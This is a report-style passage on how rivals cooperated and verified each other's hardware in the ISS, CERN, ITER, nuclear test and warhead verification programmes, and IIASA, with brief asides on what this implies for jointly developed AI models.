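NASA began to worry about Russian funding in late 1995. About a year later, Russia formally told NASA that the module would be late, and NASA delayed the launch by eight months, to December 1998. In November 1997, GAO told a House subcommittee that Russia had started paying for the work again only after more than a year of broken promises.

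By then NASA had a three-step recovery plan. It would first prepare for a further delay of up to a year. If Russia never delivered the module, NASA would replace it permanently, at an estimated cost of $750 million. In the last step, the other partners would carry on without Russia. NASA did not estimate the cost of that step, but according to GAO the extra supply flights alone would have cost billions of dollars, so keeping Russia, though it was unreliable, was much cheaper than losing it.

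When GAO reported again in August 1999, NASA had reorganised the plan into two steps. The first, costing about $261 million, protected the station against further delay. The US Naval Research Laboratory was building the Interim Control Module, which could keep the station in orbit temporarily, and NASA had modified Zarya. The second step, costing about $730 million, would give the United States its own permanent means of *reboost*, which is pushing the station back up as drag from the thin air at its altitude slowly lowers it. NASA also paid Russia to finish its work.

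| Part of the plan | Cost or estimate in 1999 |
|---|---|
| Interim Control Module and changes to Zarya | $261 million |
| American propulsion module | $540 million |
| Changes to let the shuttle reboost the station | $90 million |
| Cargo carriers for the shuttle | $100 million |
| Payment to the Russian Space Agency, 1998 | $60 million |
| Planned payment to the Russian Space Agency, 1999 | $100 million |

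These items add up to $1.15 billion, and NASA put the whole cost at about $1.2 billion. American officials had expected Russian participation to save $2 billion, so protection against Russian failure would have used up more than half of that saving. NASA took $110 million from the station's research budget to help pay for this protection. It hoped to replace the money later but expected to postpone some research.

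The $60 million subsidy also bought NASA 4,000 hours of crew time that the partners had allocated to Russia, and storage space in the Russian part of the station. The negotiators valued an hour at about $11,000, based on the rate they had agreed in 1994 for research on Mir. The hours were worth about $44 million, which leaves $16 million for the storage space. One astronaut doing 40 hours of research a week would need almost two years to use the 4,000 hours.

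NASA was paying in advance for something it could not use unless Russia finished the module, so the price mattered less than whether the money reached the factories. NASA officials began checking in October 1998 that Russia had placed the necessary orders, and in November they began checking its payments to suppliers. They found no sign that Russia had spent the money on anything else, but GAO did not verify this.

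NASA's administrator told Congress in February 1999 that any further payments would depend on the module's schedule, the state of Russia's other hardware and its plans for Mir. Russia could barely afford launches to two stations, and NASA saw any reluctance to bring Mir down on time as a severe threat to the new station.

The Zvezda module reached the launch site at Baikonur, in Kazakhstan, in May 1999, according to RussianSpaceWeb. Money was no longer the only obstacle, because two Proton rockets, the type Russia planned to use for the launch, failed that year. The launch came more than two years late. Zvezda took off on 12 July 2000 and joined the station two weeks later, according to NASA's *Zvezda Service Module*.

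Russia was not responsible for most of the station's rising cost. By 1999 Boeing, the main American contractor, expected to exceed its budget by $986 million. The rest of the development budget, which covered research facilities and operations, had grown from $8.5 billion in 1994 to over $12.4 billion.

### What became of NASA's backup plan

NASA launched neither the Interim Control Module nor the propulsion module. Flight International reported in 2000 that the $210 million Interim Control Module, carrying five tonnes of propellant, would be ready that December if Zvezda's launch or docking failed. *NASA Puts One Space Station Propulsion Vehicle on Ice* (Cowing, 2000) reports that NASA decided to stop the work once Zvezda was safely in orbit.

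The propulsion module took up more time and money but never flew. NASA accepted a proposal from Boeing in 1998, dropped it in 2000 because of rising costs and delays, and cancelled a second design in 2001, SpaceNews reported. GAO titled its report on the first attempt *Inadequate Planning and Design Led to Propulsion Module Project Failure*. NASA had spent $97 million and 19 months on that design before finding it unacceptable, according to *NASA IG criticizes Propulsion Module management* (2001).

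The second design would have cost an estimated $675 million to complete, compared with the $540 million NASA had expected in 1999. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Acquisition of the Space Station Propulsion Module* (2001) put its full cost, including operation, at $1.56 billion. The auditors concluded that the module was not worth the cost because NASA now had less need for an American propulsion system.

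The Interim Control Module was still a reasonable precaution. Two Protons had failed in 1999, and a third failure would have destroyed Zvezda. Cancelling the propulsion module is harder to judge. It saved NASA hundreds of millions of dollars when Russia was delivering, but the station continued to rely mainly on Russian engines and propellant.

### Crimea and the price of a seat

After NASA retired the shuttle in 2011, the United States also depended on Russia for transport, because only the Russian Soyuz could take crews to the station. In April 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, NASA suspended most of its contacts with the Russian government but exempted the station.

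Russian officials knew how useful Soyuz was to them. Dmitry Rogozin, a deputy prime minister whom the United States had placed under sanctions, suggested that NASA send its astronauts up with a trampoline. NASA wanted to keep the station going after 2020, but in May 2014 he said that Russia would not. The following year, Russia agreed to continue until 2024.

In August 2015 NASA's administrator, Charles Bolden, told Congress that six more Soyuz seats would cost $490 million, or about $82 million each. NASA had hired Boeing and SpaceX in September 2014 to develop American crew craft, under contracts worth up to $6.8 billion. It had started that programme before Russia annexed Crimea, but the annexation made the programme easier to defend. SpaceX's Crew Dragon first carried astronauts to the station in May 2020.

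The annexation had little effect on CERN or ITER. Russia kept its status at both, and its factories continued to make parts for ITER. CERN's co-operation agreement with Russia began a new five-year term at the end of 2019.

### CERN lets its agreement with Russia lapse

CERN reacted much more strongly in 2022. On 8 March, two weeks after the invasion began, its Council suspended Russia's observer status. In June the Council said it intended to end the co-operation agreement when the current term expired, but its resolution allowed for other decisions if the situation in Ukraine changed (CERN Council, 2022).

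Russia was not a member of CERN, so ending the relationship was legally simple. CERN's co-operation agreements normally last five years and renew automatically unless one side gives written notice at least six months before the end (CERN, 2023). The CERN Council confirmed the decision in December 2023, and co-operation ended with Belarus on 27 June 2024 and with Russia on 30 November.

The CERN Council had announced its intention 29 months in advance, which gave the laboratory time to prepare. About 1,000 scientists from Russian institutes had worked there before the invasion, including several hundred from the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research at Dubna. Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024) describes how colleagues helped people find posts elsewhere. Some had signed statements against the Russian government and could not safely go home. About 90 scientists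 found new employers in Europe or the United States and could stay. About 100 doctoral students had to leave but could use CERN's data for another year to finish their theses.

CERN and its partners also had to replace Russia's contributions. These were 2.3 million Swiss francs a year for running the experiments, which is less than 0.2 per cent of what CERN's members pay annually, and parts for upgrades worth 50 million over several years. CERN's research director, Joachim Mnich, thought that in most cases the departing Russians had passed on what they knew, but that the science might suffer in a few.

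### The exception for Dubna

CERN kept its ties with the Dubna institute (JINR) in Russia, which has its own agreement with CERN. The agreement was due to expire in January 2025, but in June 2024 the Council decided to keep it. A CERN spokesperson told Swissinfo that the institute was an international organisation, like CERN. The restrictions the Council imposed in March 2022 remain in force, according to CERN's *Support to MPAs who are affiliated to JINR*. Existing work can continue, but the two laboratories cannot start new joint projects, and only scientists who were already involved with CERN can take part.

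Ukraine's delegate to the Council, Borys Grynyov, objected that Russia dominates the Dubna institute. Physics Today, citing public records, found that Russia provided nearly 80 per cent of the institute's budget and 93 per cent of its staff.

The most detailed criticism is in *La recherche scientifique comme arme dans la guerre hybride* (Berger-Hryn’ova, 2026), by a Ukrainian physicist who works at CERN for a French laboratory. The paper points out that a design bureau in the same town as the institute develops the Kh-101 cruise missiles that Russia fires at Ukraine. The institute helped found a local university, where its staff train engineers for a drone factory. It also uses software and expertise from CERN in a computing centre that the missile bureau used to take part in. Ukraine sanctioned the institute in August 2025.

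Berger-Hryn’ova's evidence shows how knowledge from CERN could reach Russian weapons makers, but not that it has contributed to any particular weapon. The evidence still weakens CERN's argument that the institute's international membership sets it apart. Berger-Hryn’ova says that the agreement now runs until January 2030 and that 320 of the institute's scientists were working at CERN in May 2026.

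### Russian parts at ITER

ITER kept Russia as a full member and continued to receive Russian parts. On 1 November 2022 Russia shipped one of the six ring-shaped magnets that will help hold the plasma in place, according to Euronews' *Despite tensions, Russia is shipping a giant magnet to France* (2022). The magnet is nine metres across and weighs 200 tonnes. Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, supervised its construction in St Petersburg. Russia could ship it because ITER was technically exempt from the sanctions, according to Research Professional News' *France-based fusion project is technically exempt from sanctions over the war*.

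The exemption did not remove every problem. In an interview that SpaceWar published in October 2024, ITER's Director-General, Pietro Barabaschi, acknowledged "some difficulties" from the tensions with Russia.

Three members of the European Parliament asked the European Commission in May 2025 how it planned to end Russia's participation in ITER. Two months later, the energy commissioner, Dan Jørgensen, confirmed that Russia could not be excluded, according to *International Thermonuclear Experimental Reactor*, a page by Leave Russia, which campaigns for companies to leave the country. Harici's *Russia stays in ITER nuclear fusion project despite EU sanctions* reports that a member can leave only by its own choice. European Pravda's *The unpeaceful atom* (2026) argues that Russia has strengthened its position in ITER since the invasion by supplying critical components.

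In June 2026 ITER signed a new agreement on scientific and technical co-operation with the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow, where Soviet physicists built the first tokamak. The two have discussed studying *disruptions*, in which the plasma suddenly collapses and can damage the machine, and training people to operate tokamaks. The institute's director visited the site on 15 July, and Russia's science minister, Valery Falkov, followed the next day with a 20-person delegation. Falkov called ITER "a unique space of trust", according to ITER (2026). The delegation saw Russian gyrotrons, which produce microwaves to heat the plasma, and a Russian facility for testing the plugs that close the vessel's openings.

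CERN had stopped the Dubna institute from starting new joint projects, while ITER was arranging new research with Moscow. Neither ITER's founding agreement nor its need for the parts that Russia still owed required the new research.

### The station after the invasion

On the day of the invasion Rogozin, who by then ran the Russian space agency, Roscosmos, asked who would stop the station from falling on the United States or Europe if Washington blocked co-operation. In July 2022 his successor, Yuri Borisov, said that Russia would leave the project "after 2024". But that same month NASA and Roscosmos signed an agreement to exchange seats. Russian cosmonauts now fly on American craft and American astronauts on Soyuz, and neither side pays the other.

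The exchange insures against an accident that grounds one type of spacecraft. The other type can still deliver a mixed crew, so the station will have people who can operate each side's equipment. The agencies extended the agreement in November 2026, according to Lenta.ru's *НАСА и «Роскосмос» продлили соглашение о перекрестных полетах на МКС* (2026).

The worst recent disagreement was over Zvezda itself, where cracks in a passage at one end of the module have leaked air for years. On 5 June 2026 the leaks worsened, and NASA ordered its astronauts into a docked Crew Dragon to prepare for a possible evacuation. South China Morning Post's *Astronauts take shelter as air leaks worsen on International Space Station* (2026) reported that NASA and Roscosmos disagreed about how to repair the cracks. Billings (2026) reported in *Astronauts take shelter on the International Space Station due to air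 leaks* that the crew soon returned to normal work.

Less than six weeks later, on 14 July, the head of Roscosmos, Dmitry Bakanov, announced that the two sides had agreed to operate the station through 2030. In August 2025 he had said that they would begin bringing it down in 2028. The two sides have also drawn up a joint programme to end flights in late 2030. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, who had travelled to Baikonur for a Soyuz launch, said that the talks also covered common technical standards for each country's future stations, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia and U.S. Agree to Extend ISS Operations Through 2030* (2026).

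The date may change again. In October Russia's first deputy prime minister, Denis Manturov, told the upper house of parliament that the partners were discussing whether to keep operating the International Space Station until 2032. Russia still plans to start assembling its own station in 2028. The Chinese service of the Russian state news agency Sputnik reported his statement in *俄副总理：俄正在与伙伴国讨论国际空间站延期运行至2032年的问题* (2026).

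When the partners retire the space station, they will have to steer more than 400 tonnes into an empty stretch of ocean. NASA first planned to use several Russian cargo craft. In 2024 it instead hired SpaceX to build a special vehicle for up to $843 million, which reduced its dependence on Russia for the deorbit.

### Leaving the station or ITER

Under Article 28 of the space station's founding agreement, which the Dutch government published in Officiële bekendmakingen, any partner state may withdraw at any time by giving at least a year's written notice to the United States, which holds the treaty documents. The partners must then try to agree on the terms of withdrawal before the year is over, "with a view toward ensuring the continuation of the overall program".

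If Russia had given notice in March 2022, it could have left in March 2023, even if the partners had not agreed on terms. It would still have owned its modules and, unlike Canada, would have had no duty to help the United States run them. The United States would have had a year to negotiate the use of Zvezda or find another way to keep the station in orbit.

Article 26 of ITER's agreement, in the Official Journal of the European Union, makes leaving slower and more expensive. No member could give notice of withdrawal during the first ten years, which ended in October 2017, and Europe, as the host, can never withdraw. A withdrawal takes effect at the end of the financial year after the one in which the member gives notice. ITER's financial year is the calendar year, so a member that gave notice in December 2026 would leave at the end of 2027, and one that gave notice in January 2027 would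 leave at the end of 2028.

A member that leaves ITER still owes its full share of the construction cost. If it leaves once the reactor is operating, it must also pay its share of the dismantling cost. Because construction is the largest cost, these rules remove most of the financial reason to leave.

Enforcing this would be difficult. A dispute goes first to consultation and then, if either side asks, to mediation by the chair of the Council or another neutral member. The mediator has to finish within 60 days but can only recommend a solution. The case goes to arbitration only if both sides agree. Russia could therefore leave, refuse to deliver its remaining parts and refuse arbitration. The other members could do little except seek a settlement or build the parts themselves.

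Neither the space station agreement nor the ITER agreement has a clause for expelling a member. The other partners could leave together and found a new organisation, but the station's partners would have to abandon the Russian modules, and Europe cannot leave ITER.

Every ITER member will also have a veto over extending the project's agreement beyond October 2042, when its 35-year term ends. The last five years are reserved for shutting the reactor down, unless the members agree with France on a shorter period. Under the present timetable, deuterium–tritium operation starts in 2039, two years after the shutdown period is due to begin. The members can extend the agreement by up to ten years, but they must decide unanimously by October 2036. Russia, like any other member, could refuse or ask for something in return.

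### Did mutual dependence keep the partners together?

A common explanation for the station's survival is that neither side could operate it alone. The Russian modules provide most of the propulsion, while the American side supplies electricity to the Russian side and uses large gyroscopes to keep the station pointing the right way. ITER's members likewise need each other's parts. CERN could replace what Russia contributed, and it was the only one of the three to end its agreement with Russia.

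The pattern is less convincing when the legal position is taken into account:

| Relationship with | Could the others end it? | What they stood to lose | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia at CERN | Yes, by giving notice before renewal | Staff, parts and money that CERN could replace | Ended in November 2024 |
| Dubna at CERN | Yes, when the agreement expired | Mainly experienced staff | Continues, with limits on new work |
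| Russia at ITER | No | A large magnet, heating equipment and other parts | Continues, with a new research agreement |
| Russia on the station | No | Propulsion and part of the life support | Continues through 2030 |

ITER and the International Space Station needed Russian hardware most, and neither could expel Russia. Either fact could explain why Russia stayed, and three projects are too few to tell which one does. Neither fact explains well why CERN kept its agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna. CERN could have ended the agreement and did not need the institute's hardware to keep its accelerator running, but it continued for diplomatic and scientific reasons.

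Europe's Mars programme is a useful test because it depended on Russian hardware. The European Space Agency had built a rover that was due to leave for Mars in September 2022 on a Russian rocket and land on a Russian platform. In March 2022 the agency suspended the mission, although this meant finding another rocket and lander and delaying the launch by years. The agency remained Russia's partner on the International Space Station.

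The difference was probably what would happen if co-operation stopped. A rover can wait in storage, but the station had people on board and would eventually fall to Earth out of control without regular reboosts. Dependence seems to preserve co-operation best when stopping would quickly endanger both sides, and much less well when it would only cause delay and expense.

ITER is more like the rover than the station, because nobody would be in danger if Russia stopped sending parts. But ITER's own manufacturing faults had already delayed it by years, and its members had strong reasons to avoid another delay. Their dependence on Russia for construction falls with each delivery, since Russia cannot withhold a part that has already arrived. ITER still signed the agreement with the Kurchatov Institute more than three years after the ring magnet left Russia, which suggests that dependence was not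 the main reason for co-operation.

Russia could have given notice to leave the station at any time and to leave ITER from 2017, but it stayed in both. Without the International Space Station, its cosmonauts would have nowhere to go until its own station was ready. If it left ITER, it would still owe its share of the construction cost but lose its vote and its place in the experiments. Staying also gave Russia a way to show that sanctions had not isolated its scientists, as the visit by its science minister made clear.

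### Bargaining power and the cost of alternatives

Dependence may have kept the partners together, but it also let Russia charge NASA more and refuse more of its requests. In the 1990s NASA paid for Russia's own module because the station could not do without it. Two decades later NASA paid $82 million for a seat because it had no other way to get astronauts to orbit. In 2026 it could not unilaterally impose its preferred repair to Zvezda, even while its astronauts were taking shelter.

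Russia's poverty gave it bargaining power in the 1990s, which is a reason for caution about relying only on rich and competent partners. A partner can hold up a project without being hostile if it controls something on the critical path and can't deliver it.

An alternative supplier reduces this power but is expensive. The Crew Dragon is the best example of a successful one. Once NASA could launch its own crews, it stopped buying seats from Russia and began exchanging them, so co-operation continued on more equal terms. The same craft gave NASA's astronauts somewhere to shelter in June 2026. The propulsion module was a failure by comparison, because NASA spent years on it and still relied on Russia afterwards.

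Partners can therefore depend on each other too little or too much. If each side can do everything alone, either can leave easily. If one side controls an essential part and the other has no substitute, the first can demand payment or concessions. The station came closest to a balance after 2020, when each side could carry crews but neither could easily run the whole station alone.

Such a balance would be harder to create with a jointly trained AI model, because a state with its own copy of the weights could continue without its partner. The two states would have to share something else, such as the chips or the data centre, and whichever controlled it would gain some of the power that Russia had over the station.

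### Membership and renewable agreements

Russia's legal status mattered at least as much as its hardware. At CERN it had a renewable agreement, so the Council could end the relationship without proving that Russia had broken any rule. If Russia had been a member, the Council could have expelled it only with the votes of two-thirds of all members. Russia would also have had to fail to meet its obligations under CERN's convention, and it is not obvious that invading another country breaches them.

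At ITER, by contrast, Russia joined as a founding member with the same rights as the United States or China. The Europeans could not remove it, even though they host the reactor and pay almost half of the construction cost. This protects the project from political quarrels, but a government may have to keep working with a state that is attacking its neighbour.

Before they sign, governments can choose between a renewable agreement and permanent membership. A renewable agreement gives each side regular chances to leave, so the others have to plan for a departure. Permanent membership gives everyone more confidence that the work will continue, but only if they are willing to keep working with a partner whose conduct they may come to find intolerable.

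## Equipment and analysis that rivals had to trust

By keeping Russia in the space station, NASA committed its astronauts to living in modules that Russian engineers had designed, built and tested. NASA could not repeat all of that work, so it needed other evidence that the modules were safe.

### How NASA checked the Russian modules

Starting in early 1994, NASA spent two years reviewing more than 265 standards and other documents used by Russian factories, and concluded that the key standards were acceptable, according to GAO's 1999 report. But the factories could still have ignored those standards. On Zarya, which the United States was paying for, NASA's main contractor could also survey the Russians' methods, assess their tests and send people to watch.

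After problems on Mir, NASA had more to check in the Service Module. The oxygen generator that caught fire on Mir in 1997 was of a type that Russia planned to use as a backup in the module. Some cosmonauts had also permanently lost hearing from the noise on Mir, and the Service Module exceeded the new station's noise limits. The two sides agreed on changes to contain a fire and on a plan to reduce the noise, but had to leave part of the work until the module was in orbit.

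Because of its Russian hardware, the station did not meet its requirement for protection against debris. NASA planned to waive the requirement so that it could launch the Russian Service Module and add shielding in orbit. It estimated a less than 10 per cent chance that debris would puncture the module before the shielding was added. Russia had not certified the module to work without air inside, so a puncture might have cut off the station's flight control just as the crew had to leave, and the American backup software would not arrive for more than a year. NASA still judged the risk acceptable because the module would do things that nothing else on the station could.

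All of these checks looked for accidents and poor workmanship. NASA could calculate the risk from debris because debris hits a spacecraft at random, but a saboteur would choose the weakest spot. An engineer who watches a pump pass its test learns that it works under those conditions, but not whether somebody has designed a fault to appear later. NASA had little reason to look for such faults, since Russian cosmonauts would be living on the same station. Arms control negotiators did have to plan for deception, because a state may gain a great deal from it.

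### The Joint Verification Experiment

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty (1974) forbids American and Soviet underground nuclear tests of more than 150 kilotons. Each side was originally to monitor the other with its own satellites and instruments. More than a decade later neither side had ratified the treaty, because they disagreed about how to measure the size of an explosion.

The United States wanted to measure nuclear explosions with a method called CORRTEX, in which engineers lowered a cable into a hole near the nuclear device. When the device exploded, the shock wave crushed the cable, and electrical pulses showed how much of it was left from moment to moment. A bigger explosion shortened the cable faster. The Soviet Union preferred to measure seismic waves, which did not require foreigners to put equipment beside its warheads.

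In 1987 specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories met in Geneva to help the diplomats. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* describes how the two sides decided to settle the argument by trying out the methods. Each country would set off one nuclear explosion at its own test site, and teams from both countries would measure it there.

The US Air Force flew drilling and measuring equipment to the Soviet site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan. One load of CORRTEX equipment weighed 130,000 pounds (59 tonnes), according to the centre's *JVE at Nevada Test Site*. White House statements in the Reagan Library (1988) date the American explosion to 17 August 1988 and the Soviet one to 14 September.

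After the second explosion, the White House said that the experiments had demonstrated the "effectiveness and nonintrusiveness" of the CORRTEX cable method. It had favoured CORRTEX from the start, so its view was hardly impartial. Better evidence is that the Soviet Union then accepted this kind of measurement in a protocol to the treaty, which entered into force on 11 December 1990. For any test with a planned size above 50 kilotons, the visiting side could use the cable method, the seismic method or both.

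### Authentication and certification

The protocol had to deal with distrust on both sides. The visitors worried that their hosts would tamper with the equipment to make a large explosion look small, while the hosts worried that the cables would pick up signals that revealed how the warhead worked. Arms-control specialists call the inspectors' assurance that a device gives true readings *authentication* and the hosts' assurance that it leaks no secrets *certification*.

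Authentication and certification conflict because each side wants to examine the device in private, which would also let that side alter it. The inspectors cannot be sure that the readings are true if the hosts had the device last, and the hosts cannot be sure what it will record if the inspectors did.

Before the visitors used any type of equipment, the protocol let the hosts examine a sample of it for up to 45 days, with its diagrams and instructions. The hosts could reject any component that threatened their secrets or safety.

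For each test, the visitors had to deliver two identical sets of the main equipment in sealed containers. The hosts chose one set for use and added their own seals. They could open and inspect the other set for up to 30 days with no visitors present. For the sensors and cables that would go nearest the warhead, the hosts first mixed the items from both sets at random to make two new sets, then chose one.

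At the test site, the visitors fitted each measuring cable with a device that could block signals unrelated to the size of the explosion. The hosts supplied these devices, using designs both sides had approved. Until the final rehearsal, neither side could touch the devices unless the other was watching. Whenever the visitors left their recording building, both sides sealed it. The hosts also received a copy of the data.

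These rights applied only to tests conducted at least 200 days after the treaty took effect, or from late June 1991. The Soviet Union had already conducted its last nuclear test in October 1990, and the United States conducted its last in September 1992. American teams therefore never measured a Soviet explosion under the protocol, although the equipment worked and both governments had accepted it.

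### The Trilateral Initiative

Both governments were willing to reveal the size of an explosion. They were much less willing to reveal what was inside a warhead.

In September 1996 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, began the Trilateral Initiative. The two governments considered letting the IAEA permanently monitor plutonium and uranium from weapons they no longer needed, so that neither could reuse it in weapons. Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo (2010), in *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, count nearly 200 meetings over six years.

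The IAEA's inspectors normally measure how much nuclear material a plant has and what it consists of. The initiative's experts considered every method the agency used and found that each could reveal weapon secrets if inspectors saw the raw data. British scientists who later measured their own country's warheads also thought that somebody might be able to work out details of the design from such measurements.

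The experts therefore decided to use an *information barrier*. A detector measures the radiation from a closed container, and a computer compares the measurements with limits that both sides have agreed. The inspectors see only whether the object has passed or failed. To pass, it had to meet three conditions:

- It contained plutonium.
- It had no more than one part of plutonium-240 to ten parts of plutonium-239, as weapons-grade plutonium does.
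- The plutonium weighed more than a minimum agreed for each facility.

An object could pass without ever having been part of a warhead. The experts had considered confirming that each object came from a warhead, but decided that the risk to military secrets was too high. They could also have compared each object with the stored radiation signature of a known type of warhead. But inspectors would first have had to be sure that the known warhead was genuine, and the stored signature would have been secret.

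The information barrier protected the hosts but made authentication much harder. Inspectors could not check the result against the data, so a device rigged to pass everything would look like one that worked. They could test it on unclassified plutonium, but those samples might be quite unlike the objects they would later measure.

The experts considered two ways to supply the equipment. If the IAEA built it, the American and Russian governments would want to review it first, which might take as long as 18 months. The governments could instead build several copies, so that the IAEA could take one away to examine and keep the rest under seal. The experts thought this would work better, but they had not fully solved authentication when the initiative ended in 2002.

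They built and demonstrated a prototype. Their final summary reported "no technical problem" that would prevent inspections, which was optimistic because the IAEA still had no proven way to authenticate the equipment. But Cliff and colleagues attribute the initiative's end mainly to politics. The Americans wanted to submit whole plutonium cores from warheads, while the Russians wanted to melt theirs into two-kilogram balls first. Russia's representative at the IAEA asked Moscow for permission to negotiate a formal agreement but did not get it. Both countries also had new presidents with other priorities, and a separate plutonium disposal agreement had diverted attention from the initiative.

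Neither government broke a legal commitment by stopping. Shea (2001), who ran the IAEA's office for the project, had pointed out the year before in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* that the parties had made none. Scientists kept developing the equipment afterward and demonstrated another prototype in 2009.

### The UK–Norway Initiative

In 2007, Norway began working with the United Kingdom on ways for countries without nuclear weapons, like Norway, to check that a nuclear power was dismantling its warheads. Norwegian experts had warned that other countries might not trust an information barrier that the nuclear powers had designed among themselves, even if it worked. They wanted countries without nuclear weapons to take part from an early stage.

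British and Norwegian engineers agreed on one design, and each country built a prototype. A germanium detector measured gamma radiation and sent the measurements to an electronic unit. The unit showed a green light if the container held enough of the declared material and a red light if it did not, then deleted the data. It ran on batteries and used ordinary commercial electronics so that inspectors could check it more easily for changes.

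To avoid spreading weapon secrets, the engineers had programmed the prototypes to detect radioactive cobalt-60 instead of plutonium, and put some cobalt-60 in a mock bomb. The two countries also swapped roles for their exercises. Norway played "Torland", a nuclear power that was dismantling its last ten bombs, and the United Kingdom played "Luvania", which sent the inspectors.

In June 2009 the Luvanians followed one bomb through several days of dismantling in Norway. They used the barrier four times and got a green light each time. Between measurements they relied on seals to show whether anybody had opened a container or a door. They marked each seal with glitter in glue, which formed a random pattern that nobody could copy, and later compared photographs of the pattern.

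Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) reports several problems. Some seals peeled off painted walls. At times there were more inspectors than hosts, so some could have taken measurements unsupervised. Cloths covered some of the tools and could have hidden anything else Torland put underneath. Torland also supplied all the equipment in the secure area, and the teams only pretended to authenticate and certify it.

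Both teams still reported high confidence that they had met their obligations. This is weak evidence about how rivals would react, because the United Kingdom and Norway are allies and the bomb was not real. The exercise was more useful for finding practical problems, such as how long it took to apply and check so many seals.

A more basic problem was that a green light showed only that a container held the right radioactive material, not that the material came from a genuine bomb. Torland could have put the material in a dummy and kept the real weapon. The inspectors looked at the bomb's outer casing and read documents about its history, but these did not prove that it was genuine either. Persbo and Bjorningstad argue that nobody could be certain without opening the weapon, which would reveal its design, so inspectors have to accept some uncertainty.

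### Joint design, simple parts and random choice

Joint design was one of three main ways the designers of these devices could reduce distrust. When both sides design a device, each knows what it should contain and can object to anything it does not understand. This was especially important for the British and Norwegian barrier, because its users would see only a coloured light.

A joint design does not guarantee that a particular unit follows it. Simple parts help, because engineers can more easily check a simple circuit against its drawing. The British and Norwegian engineers also built their device from modules. Before a measurement, inspectors could ask the host to replace any module, and they could take the original away to examine it. After the measurement, they could examine every module except the one that had processed the secret data, which was also the one a cheat would most want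 to alter.

Random choice helps because a host that cheats cannot know which unit will be used. Suppose the host builds ten identical units and secretly alters one. The inspectors pick one at random for the measurement, so the chance that they use the altered one is 1 in 10. They then pick four of the other nine at random and take them apart. The overall chance that these include the altered unit is 4 in 10. Otherwise, it is one of the five that nobody uses or opens.

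If the inspectors opened all nine of the remaining units, they would have a 90 per cent chance of finding the altered one. They would still have a 10 per cent chance of using it, because opening the other units does not change which one they picked. But inspection does make cheating riskier. With four units opened, the host is four times as likely to get caught as to succeed.

The host could improve its chance of having an altered unit in use by altering more of them, but the inspectors would then be more likely to find one. The table assumes that they use one unit, open four others and always recognise an altered one:

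| Units altered, out of ten | Chance that an altered unit is used | Chance that inspectors find at least one | Chance that an altered unit is used and inspectors find none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| 2 | 20% | 67% | 11% |
| 3 | 30% | 83% | 8% |
| 5 | 50% | 98% | 2% |

Altering a second unit hardly improves the host's chance of success and makes the host much more likely to get caught. Altering more than two lowers its chance of success. But these figures depend heavily on how good the inspectors are. If they recognised an altered unit only half the time, their chance of finding a single one would fall from 40 to 20 per cent.

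The side that does not trust the equipment has to choose which set to inspect. Under the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, the visitors supplied two sets of equipment and the hosts chose one to inspect. If the visitors had hidden a listening device in one set, the hosts would have had an even chance of picking it. In the Trilateral Initiative, the governments would have built the copies, so the IAEA would have chosen one to examine.

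Choosing a unit at random protects only against someone who tampers with some of the units. A flaw in the design would be in every unit, just as it would be in every copy of an AI model. Somebody also has to guard the chosen unit until the measurement, or the host could alter it, so the treaty required seals from both sides.

### Why warhead checks stayed experimental

Neither information barrier came into routine use, because no treaty required one. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) explains that American–Russian treaties have mostly limited the missiles and bombers that carry warheads. Inspectors can count these large objects without measuring what is inside a warhead.

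The barriers would also have needed more work. The British and Norwegian engineers still wanted to add tests for the material's grade and a minimum mass, which the Trilateral Initiative had already included in its system. Even with those additions, the barriers would have been useful only if governments wanted to use them. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* describes how American–Russian co-operation on arms control deteriorated sharply, then worsened after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

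Research on warhead verification has continued mostly among friendly countries. The United Kingdom and Norway formed a group with the United States and Sweden in 2015, according to Hiroshima for Peace. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026), a report by VCDNP, a disarmament centre in Vienna, describes a workshop where participants were still practising verification as a table-top exercise thirty years after the Trilateral Initiative began.

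### An institute for shared analysis

The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) tried to produce analysis, which is harder to test than a detector. Its scientists used mathematical models to study problems shared by East and West, such as energy supply and pollution. President Lyndon Johnson approved the idea in 1966 as a way to improve relations with the Soviet bloc. After six years of negotiations, representatives of twelve countries signed the institute's charter in London in October 1972, according to IIASA.

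The founders of the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis balanced East and West, according to McDonald (1998) in *Scientific Cooperation as a Bridge Across the Cold War Divide*. The institute had an American director and a Soviet chairman, and each side could veto decisions. It was based near Vienna, in neutral Austria. Its members were scientific organisations instead of governments, and they included one from East Germany, which the United States did not yet recognise.

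The institute relied on openness, unlike an information barrier, which depends on secrecy. It did no confidential research, partly so that spies would have nothing to find. Its first director, Howard Raiffa, kept no confidential files and never locked his office. Members from the Eastern bloc and Japan at first wanted to approve publications in advance, but they settled for a disclaimer in each one that the views were the authors' own.

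Spending money was more awkward because Raiffa's Soviet deputy had to countersign every cheque and the two men were often in different countries. Raiffa got round this with a Ford Foundation fund that he could spend at once and ask the Council to replenish later.

The institute also avoided subjects its members were bargaining over. When Raiffa suggested a summer exercise on the law of the sea in 1974, the Council rejected it as too political. This caution made co-operation easier, but it also makes the institute's early work poor evidence that rivals would accept a shared analysis that went against their interests. McDonald, who worked there, considers the institute a success but found little evidence that the understanding it created had affected government policy.

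The American government began to withdraw its support in 1981. President Reagan's administration proposed halving the budget for the National Science Foundation's international programmes, and the foundation decided to stop paying for IIASA. It said it had other priorities, that the Soviet Union was not giving enough in return and that the research was poor. Congress restored the money for 1982, but the administration removed it from the next budget, this time also citing national security.

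The security argument came partly from an accusation of spying. In 1981 a British magazine alleged that Arkady Belozerov, the Soviet official in charge of the institute's external relations, was involved in spying on North Sea oil exploration. Belozerov denied it but resigned. Relations had also worsened for reasons unrelated to the institute. In March 1982 Reagan's science adviser wrote that continued support would be inappropriate while the United States was protesting against martial law in Poland.

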